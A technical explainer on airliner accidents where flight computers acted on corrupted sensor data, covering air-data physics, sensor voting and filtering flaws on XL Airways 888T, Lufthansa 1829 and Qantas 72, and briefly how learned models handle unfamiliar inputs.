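# Automation acting on corrupted sensor data in airliner accidents, and what it implies for learned models

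## How an airliner measures its motion and checks the measurements

An airliner's flight computers act on measurements such as outside air pressure, the angle at which the air meets the wing, and the aircraft's accelerations. They use these to hold altitude on autopilot, limit how far a pilot can raise the nose and, on some aircraft types, move the control surfaces without a pilot's command. Corrupted data are readings that differ materially from the true value, whether the fault lies in a probe, the wiring or a computer. Automation that acts on corrupted data can endanger an otherwise sound aircraft.

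Several well-documented accidents followed this pattern. Computers on XL Airways 888T (2008) discarded the one correct angle-of-attack reading. Qantas 72 (2008) pitched down in response to false spikes in data from a single unit, and Air France 447 (2009) lost its autopilot when its airspeed readings disagreed. On Lion Air 610 (2018) and Ethiopian 302 (2019), false readings from one sensor repeatedly caused a Boeing 737 MAX to pitch nose-down. Learned models, which are functions fitted to training data rather than written by hand, pose a related problem because they too may receive false or unfamiliar inputs.

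### Pressure, Mach number and airspeed

An airliner determines its airspeed from two pressures. A pitot probe, a forward-facing tube that brings the oncoming air to rest, senses total pressure. Static ports, small holes in the side of the fuselage, sense static pressure, the pressure of the surrounding air. Gracey (1980), in *Measurement of Aircraft Speed and Altitude*, defines total pressure as static pressure plus impact pressure, which the aircraft's forward speed produces.

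The ratio of total to static pressure gives the Mach number M, which is speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. For subsonic flight, a university textbook chapter, Embry-Riddle's *Airspeed Definitions & Measurement*, gives

M = √( 2/(γ−1) · [ (p_t/p_s)^((γ−1)/γ) − 1 ] )

where p_t is total pressure, p_s is static pressure and γ is the ratio of specific heats of air, 1.4. With that value the formula shortens to M = √( 5·[ (p_t/p_s)^(2/7) − 1 ] ). At 35,000 ft the static pressure is normally about 238 hectopascals (hPa). If the pitot probe senses 363 hPa, the ratio is 1.53 and the aircraft is flying at Mach 0.80, an ordinary cruise speed.

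The airspeed on the pilots' displays depends on the difference between the two pressures. The formula in Aerodynamics4Students' *Aircraft Performance* uses sea-level constants in place of local ones, and for air it comes to

V = a₀ · √( 5·[ ((p_t − p_s)/p₀ + 1)^(2/7) − 1 ] )

with a₀ = 661 knots (the speed of sound at sea level) and p₀ = 1013 hPa. The same cruise then gives 272 knots, although the aircraft is really moving through the thin air at 461. The lower figure is the more useful one for flying, because it closely follows the dynamic pressure ½ρV², and lift depends on dynamic pressure.

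Now suppose that ice crystals partly block the probe and the pressure inside it drops to about 254 hPa. The formula returns Mach 0.3. The French investigation bureau's report on Air France 447, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), works out what an Airbus A330-200 would then compute while flying into a 30-knot headwind:

| Quantity | True value | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
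| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Altitude | 35,000 ft | about 34,700 ft |
| Displayed airspeed | 272 kt | 97 kt |
| Outside air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| True airspeed | 461 kt | 182 kt |
| Wind | 30 kt headwind | 249 kt tailwind |

One wrong pressure measurement has corrupted six outputs, including altitude. The static ports on this type read slightly high in cruise, and the computer corrects their readings by an amount that depends on Mach number, so an error in Mach number shifts the altitude.

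### Angle of attack

Angle of attack is the angle between the wing's reference line and the oncoming air. It differs from pitch, which is the angle between the fuselage and the horizon. An aircraft sinking fast with its nose level, for example, has a high angle of attack but zero pitch. Above a critical angle of attack, the airflow separates from the wing, lift drops and the wing stalls.

The angle-of-attack sensor is a small vane on the forward fuselage that swings to line up with the airflow. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), its report on Qantas 72, describes the A330's vane, which can turn 65° either way. A computer corrects the vane's angle for a fixed 25° offset, then adjusts the result for the position of the flaps and slats. The A330 normally flies at an angle of attack between 1° and 10°, and at 2° to 3° in cruise. Like most airliners, it does not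 show the angle of attack to the pilots.

### The ADIRU and its validity flag

A computer called the air data inertial reference unit, or ADIRU, does this work. The A330 has three, each with its own pitot probe and vane. One part of the unit turns pressures, temperature and vane angle into about 30 air-data values. Another part uses accelerometers and rotation sensors to produce about 60 inertial values, including attitude, heading and ground speed. Almost every air-data value is a fresh measurement, so a momentary error disappears with the next sample. Inertial values build on earlier ones, so an error in them persists.

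Each value travels with a flag, the sign/status matrix, that marks it as valid or invalid. The flag's four settings indicate normal operation, a failure of the sending unit, an inability to compute the value for some other reason, and a ground test. Receiving computers ignore data with an invalid flag. A flag can also depend on a different sensor. The BEA explains that the A330 treats all its angle-of-attack values as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, because the airflow may be too weak to align the vanes.

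The flag can indicate a fault only if the unit detects the fault itself. Otherwise, the unit transmits the wrong number marked "normal operation", just as it would a correct one. Flight control computers therefore run their own checks on the data they receive.

### The lift relation

Physics supplies one such check. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρV²S·C_L(α)

where ρ is air density, V is true airspeed, S is wing area and C_L is the lift coefficient. The coefficient grows almost in a straight line with the angle of attack α until the wing approaches its critical angle. In steady level flight lift equals weight W, so for a known air density and wing the relation ties speed, angle of attack and weight together. Any two of them give the third:

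- W = ½ρV²S·C_L(α)
- V = √( 2W / (ρS·C_L(α)) )
- C_L(α) = 2W / (ρV²S), from which the wing's lift curve gives α

Air France 447, an A330 with a wing of about 360 m², weighed 205.5 tonnes at the time of its accident. At Mach 0.8 and 35,000 ft, the dynamic pressure is about 10,700 pascals, and C_L for an aircraft of that weight and wing area comes to 0.52. With the false Mach 0.3 in the same equation, C_L comes to about 3.7, more than twice what an airliner's wing can produce with its flaps retracted. If the accelerometers still register normal weight, the speed reading must be wrong. Engineers use the term analytical redundancy for estimating a quantity from other measurements and a physical model, to check or replace its own sensor.

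A one-degree error in the angle-of-attack vane would distort the speed estimate far more in cruise than near the ground. Along the straight part of the lift curve, V² times the wing's angle above zero lift stays constant, so for small changes in angle, the speed changes per degree by V divided by twice that angle. At 272 knots, with the wing about 5.4° above its zero-lift angle, this gives 25 knots per degree. The BEA gives the same figure for cruise, but only 5 knots per degree for takeoff and approach.

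In turns and gusts, lift no longer equals weight, so the estimate also needs the measured acceleration. Flaps and Mach number change the lift curve. Beyond the critical angle the curve turns down, so one lift coefficient can correspond to two angles.

### Checks on the data

A plausibility check compares a reading with physical limits, its own recent history or other quantities, and does not need a duplicate sensor. The lift relation can serve as such a check, but simpler ones are more common.

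A range check tests whether a value lies between fixed limits. The A330 leaves its normal mode of control if the angle-of-attack value it is using falls outside −10° to +30°. A wrong value of 20° passes this check, even in a cruise where the true angle is 2°.

A rate check measures how fast a value changes. The A330's flight control computers react when the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, so a drop from 272 to 235 knots within a second triggers the check. A false reading that falls by only 20 knots each second would go from 272 to 97 knots in under nine seconds without triggering it.

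When several sensors measure the same quantity, a computer can vote on their readings to choose one value. Suppose three units report 2.1°, 2.4° and 9.0°. The mean is 4.5°, which no unit measured, but the median is 2.4° and would stay there even if the high reading rose to 50°. The computer can also find a faulty unit by comparing each reading with the median. If the threshold were 3°, it would reject the unit reporting 9.0°. The A330 uses the median for most ADIRU values, though angle of attack had its own rule, which failed on Qantas 72. If one airspeed reading drops out, the computers average the other two. If those two drift apart, the computers reject both, because a disagreement between two readings doesn't show which is wrong.

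Sensors also disagree briefly for harmless reasons, such as turbulence, so a monitor acts only after a disagreement has lasted for a set period, called the confirmation time. According to the ATSB, the A330 compared its three angle-of-attack values 25 times a second. If one value deviated for more than one second, the computer rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight, with no message to the crew. A shorter confirmation time would reject good sensors more often, while a longer one would leave the computer dependent for longer on some other protection against the bad value, such as using the median.

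Voting depends on sensors failing independently. In a common-mode failure, a single cause makes several redundant sensors or computers fail in the same way. If three probes each fail at random once in 10,000 hours, all three would fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. But if an icing cloud that blocks all three turns up once in a million hours, the true risk is a million times greater. Sensors can also be shared by design. The A330 has only two air-temperature probes, and one feeds both ADIRU 1 and ADIRU 3. If that probe reads −5 °C when the correct value is −26 °C, both units report −5 °C, and the median is also −5 °C.

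### Control laws

The A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, so the pilots' sidesticks send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. A control law is the rule the computers use to turn pilot inputs and sensor data into those movements. Airbus uses three levels of control law.

- Normal law keeps the aircraft inside safe limits of attitude, speed, load and angle of attack. Even with the stick held fully back, the computers keep the wing below its stall angle.
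- Alternate law takes over after certain failures. It drops some of these protections, including the one against high angle of attack, but a stall warning remains.
- Direct law moves the control surfaces in proportion to the pilot's stick and pedals, with no protections.

Reversion is the switch to a simpler control law when the flight computers classify the data used by the current law as invalid. It protects the aircraft from false data by turning off the functions that depend on accurate readings.

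### How rare a failure must be

Regulators tie the permitted frequency of a failure to its consequences. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets out the scale in an advisory circular, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
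| Major | Significant loss of margin, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

An airliner's design must not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA counts failures with a common cause as a single failure, so three probes that one cloud can block do not count as three independent probes.

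According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from a target of less than one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. A large aircraft was assumed to have 100 different failure conditions that could kill, so each was allowed a hundredth of that rate. Manufacturers have to use analysis to argue that they meet the limit, because service experience cannot confirm so low a rate. The whole A330 and A340 fleet had flown just over 28 million hours by the time of the ATSB's report. These figures apply to failures, not to mistakes in requirements or software, which the FAA expects manufacturers to control through disciplined development and testing.

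### Learned models and unfamiliar inputs

The checks described so far are rules that engineers wrote, whereas a learned model's behaviour comes from its training data. An input unlike that data is called out-of-distribution. For example, a neural network could be trained on recordings of routine A330 flights to estimate airspeed from angle of attack, weight, altitude and engine thrust. Nearly all its training examples would have an angle of attack between 1° and 10°, so the input from a real stall at 40° would be out-of-distribution. The network would still produce an airspeed, with no validity flag unless engineers added a separate check.

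An input can also be unfamiliar because of how its values combine. An angle of attack of 9° is ordinary on approach and an airspeed of 272 knots is ordinary in cruise, but the two together in level cruise are inconsistent with the relation between lift, speed and angle of attack. Checking the range of each value separately would miss the conflict.

Unfamiliar data differs from corrupted data. The readings in a real stall may all be correct even if no training flight contained them, while an angle-of-attack vane frozen at 3° gives a false reading that looks like normal cruise.

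### Kinds of evidence

Accident reports trace the data through one aircraft in detail, often second by second, but cover few flights. Mathematical guarantees about voting and monitoring hold only under stated assumptions. Redesign and certification records show what manufacturers changed and what regulators accepted. For learned models the evidence is mostly experimental, and how much it shows depends on how closely the test inputs resemble real sensor faults.

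## XL Airways 888T and Lufthansa 1829: two frozen vanes outvote a working one

XL Airways Germany flight 888T was a check flight in an Airbus A320, registered D-AXLA, that the airline had leased from Air New Zealand. The lease was ending, and the agreement called for a programme of in-flight checks before the aircraft was returned. It took off from Perpignan in southern France on 27 November 2008 with two XL Airways pilots at the controls, an Air New Zealand pilot in the observer's seat and four other passengers. According to the BEA investigators' *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, the crew lost control while checking the function that prevents a stall. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all seven people.

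Two of the three angle-of-attack vanes had frozen in place, so the function never activated. Six years later, two frozen vanes on a Lufthansa A321 caused the same function to activate in normal flight and push the nose down.

### Water in the sensors

D-AXLA had spent more than three weeks at Perpignan for maintenance and repainting. On 24 November, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage with fresh water. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the A320 maintenance manual requires the gap between each angle-of-attack sensor and the fuselage to be taped over before rinsing. The workers at Perpignan left the sensors unprotected, and water entered sensors 1 and 2. In flight, electrical heating keeps ice off the vanes but does not warm the inside of the sensor body.

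Albright (2016) reproduces much of the BEA's final report, including its timeline in UTC. The aircraft reached 32,000 ft at about 15:03. Between 15:04 and 15:06 the water froze and both vanes stopped moving, vane 1 at 4.2° and vane 2 at 3.8°. These are local angles, measured in the disturbed air beside the fuselage before any correction. Both were normal for cruise, and the vanes stayed there for the remaining 40 minutes of the flight.

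### How the false readings passed

Range and rate checks could not catch these readings, because 4° is an ordinary angle and a frozen vane produces no sudden change. The only remaining check was to compare the sensors with each other.

The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, explains this comparison for the Lufthansa A321, a longer version of the A320. The flight control computers receive one angle from each air data reference (ADR), the part of an ADIRU that processes pressures and vane angle. They calculate the mean of the three angles and reject any ADR whose angle is too far from it. As long as ADRs 1 and 2 both pass, the computers use only those two angles to control the aircraft and the third only for comparison.

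If two vanes are stuck at an angle b and the third correctly measures a, the mean is (2b + a)/3. The working vane differs from the mean by two-thirds of the gap between a and b, and each stuck vane by one-third, so the correct reading always crosses the threshold first. For example, if the stuck vanes read 4° and the true angle is 10°, the mean is 6°, which is 4° from the working vane's reading and 2° from the stuck vanes' readings.

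A single rinse had disabled two of the three sensors, and the vote could not detect this common-mode failure. The BEA found that the monitoring system gave the crew no warning because the vanes had stopped at almost the same time and angle. Airspeed voting has the same weakness. An Airbus procedure reproduced in *UNRELIABLE SPEED INDIC/ADR CHECK PROC* warns that if two false airspeeds drift together, the computers will reject the correct third source and keep using the two wrong ones.

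### What the false angle disabled

The crew wanted to see the stall protection work. In this check, the pilot reduces thrust to idle and lets the aircraft slow by about one knot per second. As the speed falls and the angle of attack rises, three thresholds should come into play:

- At an angle called AlphaProt, the protection activates and automatic trim stops.
- At AlphaFloor, the engines go to maximum thrust.
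- At AlphaMax, the aircraft holds its angle below the stall even with the sidestick fully back.

Airbus's manual for customer acceptance flights specifies 14,000 ft for the check. The crew began it at about 4,000 ft and levelled off at 3,000.

The computers were still using angles of about 4°, so none of the thresholds triggered. At 15:44:58 the aircraft slowed through 107 knots, the minimum speed at which the protection should have held it, and kept slowing.

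The false angle also corrupted the limit speeds on the pilots' displays. The BEA found that the speeds shown for AlphaProt and AlphaMax were too low and directly proportional to the current airspeed. The lift relation explains why. For a given weight and flap setting, it puts the speed at which the wing would reach AlphaProt at

V_prot = V · √( (α − α₀) / (α_prot − α₀) )

where V is the current airspeed, α the measured angle of attack, α₀ the angle of zero lift and α_prot the AlphaProt angle.

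Suppose the wing is 5° above its zero-lift angle at 200 knots, and AlphaProt is 15° above that angle. The formula gives a limit of 115 knots. At 120 knots the true angle has risen to 13.9° above zero lift, and the limit is still 115 knots. But if the vanes are frozen at the 200-knot angle, the square root never changes, and at 120 knots the formula gives only 69, so the displayed limit falls as the aircraft slows and the aircraft never reaches it.

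Automatic trim was the third function affected. It adjusts the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, so the pilot does not have to keep holding the stick back. Had the protection been active, automatic trim could not have moved the stabiliser any further nose-up. Because it was not, the stabiliser moved from −4.4° to −11.2°, its nose-up stop, in the 35 seconds before the stall warning.

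### The stall warning from vane 3

The stall warning sounded at 15:45:05, at 99 knots and 2,910 ft, with the nose 18.6° above the horizon. Vanes 1 and 2 were still stuck near 4°, so only vane 3 could have triggered it. The BEA concluded that vane 3 was working at that moment because the warning sounded close to its threshold angle for the landing configuration. Evidently, a single vane could trigger the warning even though the flight controls were using the other two.

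The captain applied full thrust and, within seconds, pushed the stick forward. The aircraft rolled from side to side at a high angle of attack, and the airspeeds from ADRs 1 and 2 diverged. This divergence led the computers to reject all three ADRs, according to the report as quoted in *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes*, a pilots' forum thread (CONF iture, vilas and colleagues, 2015). At 15:45:15 the controls reverted to direct law, which has no automatic trim.

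Reversion did not undo the trim already applied, so the stabiliser stayed at its nose-up stop, and full thrust pushed the nose up further. The displays showed USE MAN PITCH TRIM, an instruction to turn the trim wheel by hand, but nobody did. Even with the stick fully forward, the captain could not keep the nose down. The nose rose to 57° and the speed fell below 40 knots. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

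### The CHECK GW message

The aircraft calculated its weight in two ways, and comparing the results exposed the false angle without relying on the vote between the vanes. The flight augmentation computers, which also produce the limit speeds, derived the weight from angle of attack. The flight management system subtracted the fuel burned from the takeoff weight. According to PIA's *A318/A319/A320/A321 Flight Crew Operating Manual* (2018), a message appears when the two weights differ by more than 7 tonnes.

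With a frozen angle-of-attack reading, the weight calculated from the lift equation is proportional to the square of the displayed airspeed. For a 60-tonne aircraft at a fixed flap setting, a 6% drop in speed lowers the result by 7 tonnes. If the calculation were correct at 160 knots, it would give 34 tonnes at 120 knots.

According to the BEA, the mismatch produced the message CHECK GW, for "gross weight", on the control and display unit, a keypad and screen that pilots use mainly for flight planning. The crew did not notice it. One contributor to *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* objected that nobody could establish whether the crew had been shown the message, though the BEA's findings list it as displayed. Another thought it should have been a clear sign of an angle-of-attack problem to a crew about to rely on the stall protection.

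It was at best an indirect sign, because a wrong takeoff weight, airspeed or angle of attack can each make the two weights disagree, and the message mentioned only weight. The mismatch also had no effect on the flight controls, which stayed in normal law and kept using the frozen vanes.

The computers could have used the same physics to identify the faulty vanes. Weight calculated from vane 3 alone should have matched the fuel record, while weights calculated from vanes 1 and 2 would have moved away from it as the aircraft slowed. This assumes that vane 3 was working throughout the slowdown, which the BEA established only for the moment of the stall warning. A simpler check, also raised in the forum thread, would reject any vane whose reading had not moved for several minutes while speed, altitude and thrust changed.

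The BEA attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control after an improvised demonstration, at a time when the blocked sensors prevented the protections from activating. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, a summary of the investigation, lists six recommendations to the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Three were to set rules for flights without paying passengers. The others were to test equipment in a way that reproduces its installation on the aircraft, study how crews learn that the control law has changed, and improve training for an approaching stall. None involved changing the voting logic or strengthening the response to a weight mismatch.

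### The same angle at high speed

An angle of attack of 4° is far below AlphaProt when an aircraft is slow and has its flaps out. But AlphaProt decreases as Mach number rises, so near cruise speed the same reading can exceed it and make the computers respond to a stall that isn't happening.

Regulators had known since at least 1990 that two vanes reading high could cause this. *Positionnement simultané à haute incidence des sondes d'incidence* (1991), a directive from the French civil aviation authority (DGAC), revised an order in force since February 1990. The order required airlines to disconnect the wiring to the small motors used for testing the vanes in A320 angle-of-attack sensors 2 and 3, in case two vanes moved to a high angle together and the computers commanded the nose down.

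Ice later produced the same hazard. The FAA describes an A330 on which all the angle-of-attack vanes became blocked during a climb. The autopilot disconnected, and the protection activated as the Mach number increased. Investigators suspected the conical plates fitted with the sensors. EASA (2012) warned in an emergency directive that two or three vanes blocked at the same angle could cause a nose-down command that pilots might be unable to counter even with the stick fully back. A new flight manual page, EASA's *A318/A319/A320/A321 Airplane Flight Manual* (2012), told crews in that situation to leave one ADR on and turn two off. The page applied only to aircraft with certain modifications.

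### Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014 a Lufthansa A321 left Bilbao for Munich in the rain, with 109 people on board. According to the BFU's report, it took off at 07:48 local time. The recorded angle of attack from vane 1 stopped changing at 07:56, and the one from vane 2 stopped a minute later. The outside air was about −35 °C. According to Airbus's analysis, the computers used an angle of 4.5°.

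As the aircraft climbed and its Mach number increased, AlphaProt fell below the frozen reading. The protection takes over only when the angle is 1° above AlphaProt if the autopilot is on. The pilots noticed that the band marking the protection was rising unusually fast on their speed displays, and at 08:03:52 the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose slightly. The aircraft was then at Mach 0.675, and AlphaProt was 4.2°, 0.3° below the frozen reading. With the autopilot off, that was enough to activate the protection at once.

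When the protection is active and the pilot releases the stick, the computers lower the nose until the measured angle falls to AlphaProt. On this flight the vanes were stuck, so the measured angle could not fall and the nose kept going down. The co-pilot pulled the stick back as far as three-quarters of its travel, but the nose still went from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 ft per minute.

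The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and stopped the descent at about 27,000 ft, some 4,000 ft below where it began. By 08:05:20 the aircraft was flying level at Mach 0.79, but the commander had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back to keep it level. At 08:04:54 the flight control computers had rejected ADR 3, the only one with a working vane, because its angle of attack differed too much from the other two.

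Pulling the stick back raises the computers' target angle of attack from AlphaProt up to AlphaMax at full back stick. At Mach 0.675 AlphaMax was 5.8°, so a pilot could still command more than the frozen 4.5°. But AlphaMax falls as Mach number rises. Once it drops below the frozen reading, the computers keep lowering the nose even at full back stick. This is the worst case that EASA had warned about.

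The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook and exchanged messages with Lufthansa's technicians on the ground. The aircraft had already automatically sent the technicians the angles from all three units. The crew switched off ADR 3 at the technicians' suggestion, but this changed nothing because the flight control computers had already excluded its data. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen, and five minutes later they wrote that switching off ADR 2 might be enough.

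The crew did so at 08:59. With ADR 3 already rejected, the flight control computers had only ADR 1 left. The computers then reverted to alternate law, which has no such protection, so the pilots, who had been pulling back for almost an hour, could stop. Automatic trim and the autopilot worked again even though vane 1 was still frozen. The aircraft landed safely at 09:49.

### Changes after the incident

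On 8 December 2014 Airbus sent airlines a bulletin telling crews to switch off two of the three ADRs if the protection activates wrongly. The next day EASA made the procedure mandatory for the A320 family and issued a similar directive for the A330 and A340, according to EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2014). The procedure is meant to leave the flight control computers with too little data to stay in normal law. Its drawback is that false stall warnings remain possible, according to AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014).

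The cause of the freezing is less clear for the Lufthansa vanes than for those in the Perpignan accident. The manufacturer examined all three Lufthansa sensors with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. Later evidence pointed to the sensor designs. UTC Aerospace had made the Lufthansa sensors, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* quotes EASA's finding that certain sensors from UTC Aerospace and Sextant/Thomson seemed more vulnerable to adverse conditions than the latest Thales model, which Thales had designed to perform better in heavy rain.

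EASA ordered airlines to replace the affected sensors, and to inspect certain Thales sensors regularly and test their heating. The US Department of Transportation later published a rule that replaced the emergency-procedure directive for the A320 family with similar requirements. New sensors make it less likely that two vanes will freeze at the same time, but they do not change how the computers choose between the readings if that happens.

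## Qantas 72: false spikes pass through the filter

On XL Airways 888T and Lufthansa 1829, two false angle-of-attack readings outweighed a correct one. On Qantas 72, only one of the three readings was false, but the flight control computers still acted on it. The false reading came in short spikes, and a flaw in the A330's filter let through a spike with the right timing.

The aircraft, an Airbus A330-303, left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. According to the ATSB, it was cruising in clear weather at 37,000 ft when ADIRU 1 began sending wrong values at 04:40:26 UTC. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected. The crew then received brief, false stall and overspeed warnings.

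At 04:42:27 the nose dropped abruptly, to 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the elevators did not respond for about two seconds. The aircraft lost about 150 ft in those two seconds and a total of 690 ft over 23 seconds, then returned to 37,000 ft. A second, milder pitch-down followed at 04:45:08. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed at 05:32.

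The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened.

### An altitude labelled as an angle

ADIRU 1, a Northrop Grumman LTN-101, sent each value to other computers as a 32-bit message. Eight bits held a label identifying the quantity, 19 held its value and two held the validity flag. The same value bits mean different things under different labels. For example, the bit that represents 32,768 ft in an altitude message represents 45° in an angle-of-attack message. In both, each lower bit represents half as much as the bit above it.

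This explains the size of the first spike. In binary, 37,000 ft is 32,768 + 4,096 + 128 + 8. Under an angle-of-attack label, the same bits give 45° + 5.625° + 0.18° + 0.01°, or about 50.8°. The flight data recorder stored angle of attack in steps of about 0.35°, so it dropped the two smallest terms, leaving 50.625°. It recorded exactly this value at 04:40:34, when the true angle was about 2°.

The evidence for mixed-up labels is strongest for Mach number. The ATSB found that 88% of the false Mach values matched the aircraft's altitude at that moment, bit for bit, both in cruise and during the descent. Only 28% of the false airspeed values matched it. The first angle-of-attack spike of 50.625° matched the altitude, and so did the first spike of 16.875° later in the flight, but subsequent 16.875° spikes did not. Some of the false angles may therefore have been old values left in memory or values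 of a quantity that the recorders did not store.

Altitude was a likely source of mix-ups because the unit sent four versions of it, each 16 times a second. The air data were correct between spikes, so the sensors and calculations were working. The investigators traced the fault to the processor module, at the stage where it combined calculated values with their labels. They could not find what triggered it. They judged software errors, physical damage and radio interference unlikely, but had too little evidence to confirm or rule out a particle strike.

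### Why the self-tests missed the spikes

The LTN-101 tested itself continuously, and Northrop Grumman had estimated that these tests would detect 98.5% of failures in the processor module. The tests detected part of this failure, and the unit marked nearly all its inertial data as invalid. The crew received a fault message for the inertial part of the unit. But the unit sent most of its air data, including the false angles, marked as normal.

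Each test that might have exposed the false angles had a limitation:

- **Range test.** The unit accepted any angle of attack from −40° to +90°, so 50.6° was within limits. The test also came too early, before the unit attached the labels. Two Mach spikes of 1.016 went out as valid even though the upper limit was 1.
- **Parity bit.** This extra bit lets a receiver detect some changes to a message in transit. The unit added it after assembling the message, so a message with the wrong label still had a correct parity bit.
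- **Loop test.** The unit regularly sent a dummy message and read it back. This checked the transmitters, but not whether the processor had put the right value under each label.
- **Comparison with pitch.** In straight and level flight at Mach 0.75 or above, the unit compared angle of attack with pitch and looked for a difference of 0.6° or more. This was a genuine plausibility check, but it could only produce a maintenance message. It also needed valid inertial data, which the unit no longer had.

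The ADIRUs also compared their angles with one another, but only during takeoff. The ATSB considered it impractical to test every stage of the processing, because the added complexity could have made the unit slower and less reliable.

### How the A330 filtered angle of attack

The flight control computers were the next line of defence. Call the values from the three ADIRUs angle 1, angle 2 and angle 3. Simplified slightly, the algorithm worked like this:

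1. Every 40 milliseconds, read the three angles and find their median.
2. If any angle differs from the median by more than a set threshold for more than 1 second, reject that ADIRU's air data for the rest of the flight.
3. In normal operation, use the average of angles 1 and 2, and limit how fast this average can change.
4. If angle 1 or angle 2 differs from the median by more than the threshold, ignore both and keep using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
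5. When the 1.2 seconds end, take the average of the current angles 1 and 2 for one sample, without comparing them with the median and without limiting the change.
6. Return to step 3.

The two time limits dealt with most faults. If angle 1 jumped to a false value and stayed there, the computers would reject it in step 2 after 1 second, while they were still using the stored value, and then continue with angles 2 and 3. If angle 1 spiked briefly and recovered, the spike would be over before the 1.2 seconds ended. The computers filtered out almost all the spikes on Qantas 72, including every one in the nearly two minutes before the first pitch-down.

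### Why Airbus did not use the median

The A330 usually used the median of its sensor readings, but for angle of attack it used the average of vanes 1 and 2 because of where the vanes were. Vane 1 was on the left side of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 were close together on the right. In a sideslip, when the aircraft moves partly sideways through the air, the two sides can give different readings. For example, if the true angle is 5° but the left vane reads 3° and both right vanes read 7°, the median is 7°, while the average of vanes 1 and 2 is 5°.

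The first version of the A330 and A340 algorithm came from the A320 and had no 1.2-second memory. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, both right-hand vanes briefly gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected the correct reading from the left vane. Airbus added the memory period in the redesign that followed.

That redesign also introduced the flaw. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could safely use an old angle while manoeuvring. The designers therefore required the computers to take a current value at the end of every memory period before another period could start. They did not require a check that this value was correct. Nor did they limit the change for that sample, possibly because the true angle could have changed considerably during the memory period.

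### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

A false angle could pass through the filter if one spike started the memory period and ended within a second, and a second was present when the period ended. Step 2 would not reject the unit, because neither spike lasted long enough. Step 5 would then accept the second spike as a good reading.

Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with these values:

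| Time from start of first spike | Angle 1 | Angle 2 | Angle used by the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored) |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° |
| After 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | falling gradually from 26° |

The average of 50.6° and 2.3° is 26.45°, which the ATSB gives as 26°. The limit on the rate of change had not applied when the angle jumped up, but it slowed the fall back down, so the false value lasted longer than the spike.

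The median would have been about 2.3°. The recorder did not store angle 3, but ADIRU 3 was working normally. Because 50.6° was the highest of the three readings, the median would have been the higher of the two correct ones, even if the spike had reached 90°. Averaging all three would have given about 18°.

A range check on each angle could also have stopped this spike. The A330 applied its limits of −10° to +30° only to the average of the two angles. The average was 26°, so it passed, even though one of the angles was 50.6°. The ATSB lists three features that could have prevented the problem or reduced its effect: range checks on the individual inputs, limits on how fast each input can change, and a comparison between angle of attack and pitch.

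### From a false angle to 10° of elevator

Two separate functions responded to the 26°, and the computers added their commands together.

High angle-of-attack protection could move the elevators by up to 4° in the conditions of this flight. The other function, anti pitch-up compensation, works only above Mach 0.65 with the flaps and landing gear retracted. At high Mach numbers and high angles of attack, the tips of a swept wing can stall first, which moves the centre of lift forward and tends to raise the nose. To counter this, the function could add up to 6° of nose-down elevator.

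Together the two functions commanded 10° of nose-down elevator, out of a possible 15°, and the recorder showed a maximum of 10.3°. Both functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

A larger error would have done less harm. If angle 1 had been above 57.7°, the average would have exceeded 30° and the computers would have switched to alternate law. That would have removed the high angle-of-attack protection, leaving only 6° of nose-down elevator.

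Airbus could match the second pitch-down only with a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes and two memory periods. The aircraft reverted to alternate law at about the time of the fourth spike, so only the anti pitch-up function remained. The recorded elevator movement peaked at 5.4°.

### Why the duplicate channels did not help

The A330 has three primary flight control computers, and each contains two channels with separate processors, memories and power supplies. The command channel calculates how the control surfaces should move. The monitor channel repeats the calculation and compares the results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels so that a programming mistake in one was unlikely to appear in the other.

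Both teams worked from the same flawed specification, however, and both channels received the same spikes from ADIRU 1. Each channel therefore calculated an angle of attack of about 26° and commanded nose-down elevator. This was a common-mode failure caused by a design rule rather than by water or ice.

The channels did eventually disagree, because Airbus had deliberately left their clocks unsynchronised. They sampled the spikes at slightly different times, so their false angles did not rise and fall together. During the first pitch-down, the monitor channel in computer 1 detected that the elevators' position differed from the one it had calculated. Control of the elevators passed to computer 2, which used the same algorithm. Less than three minutes later, computer 2 commanded the second pitch-down.

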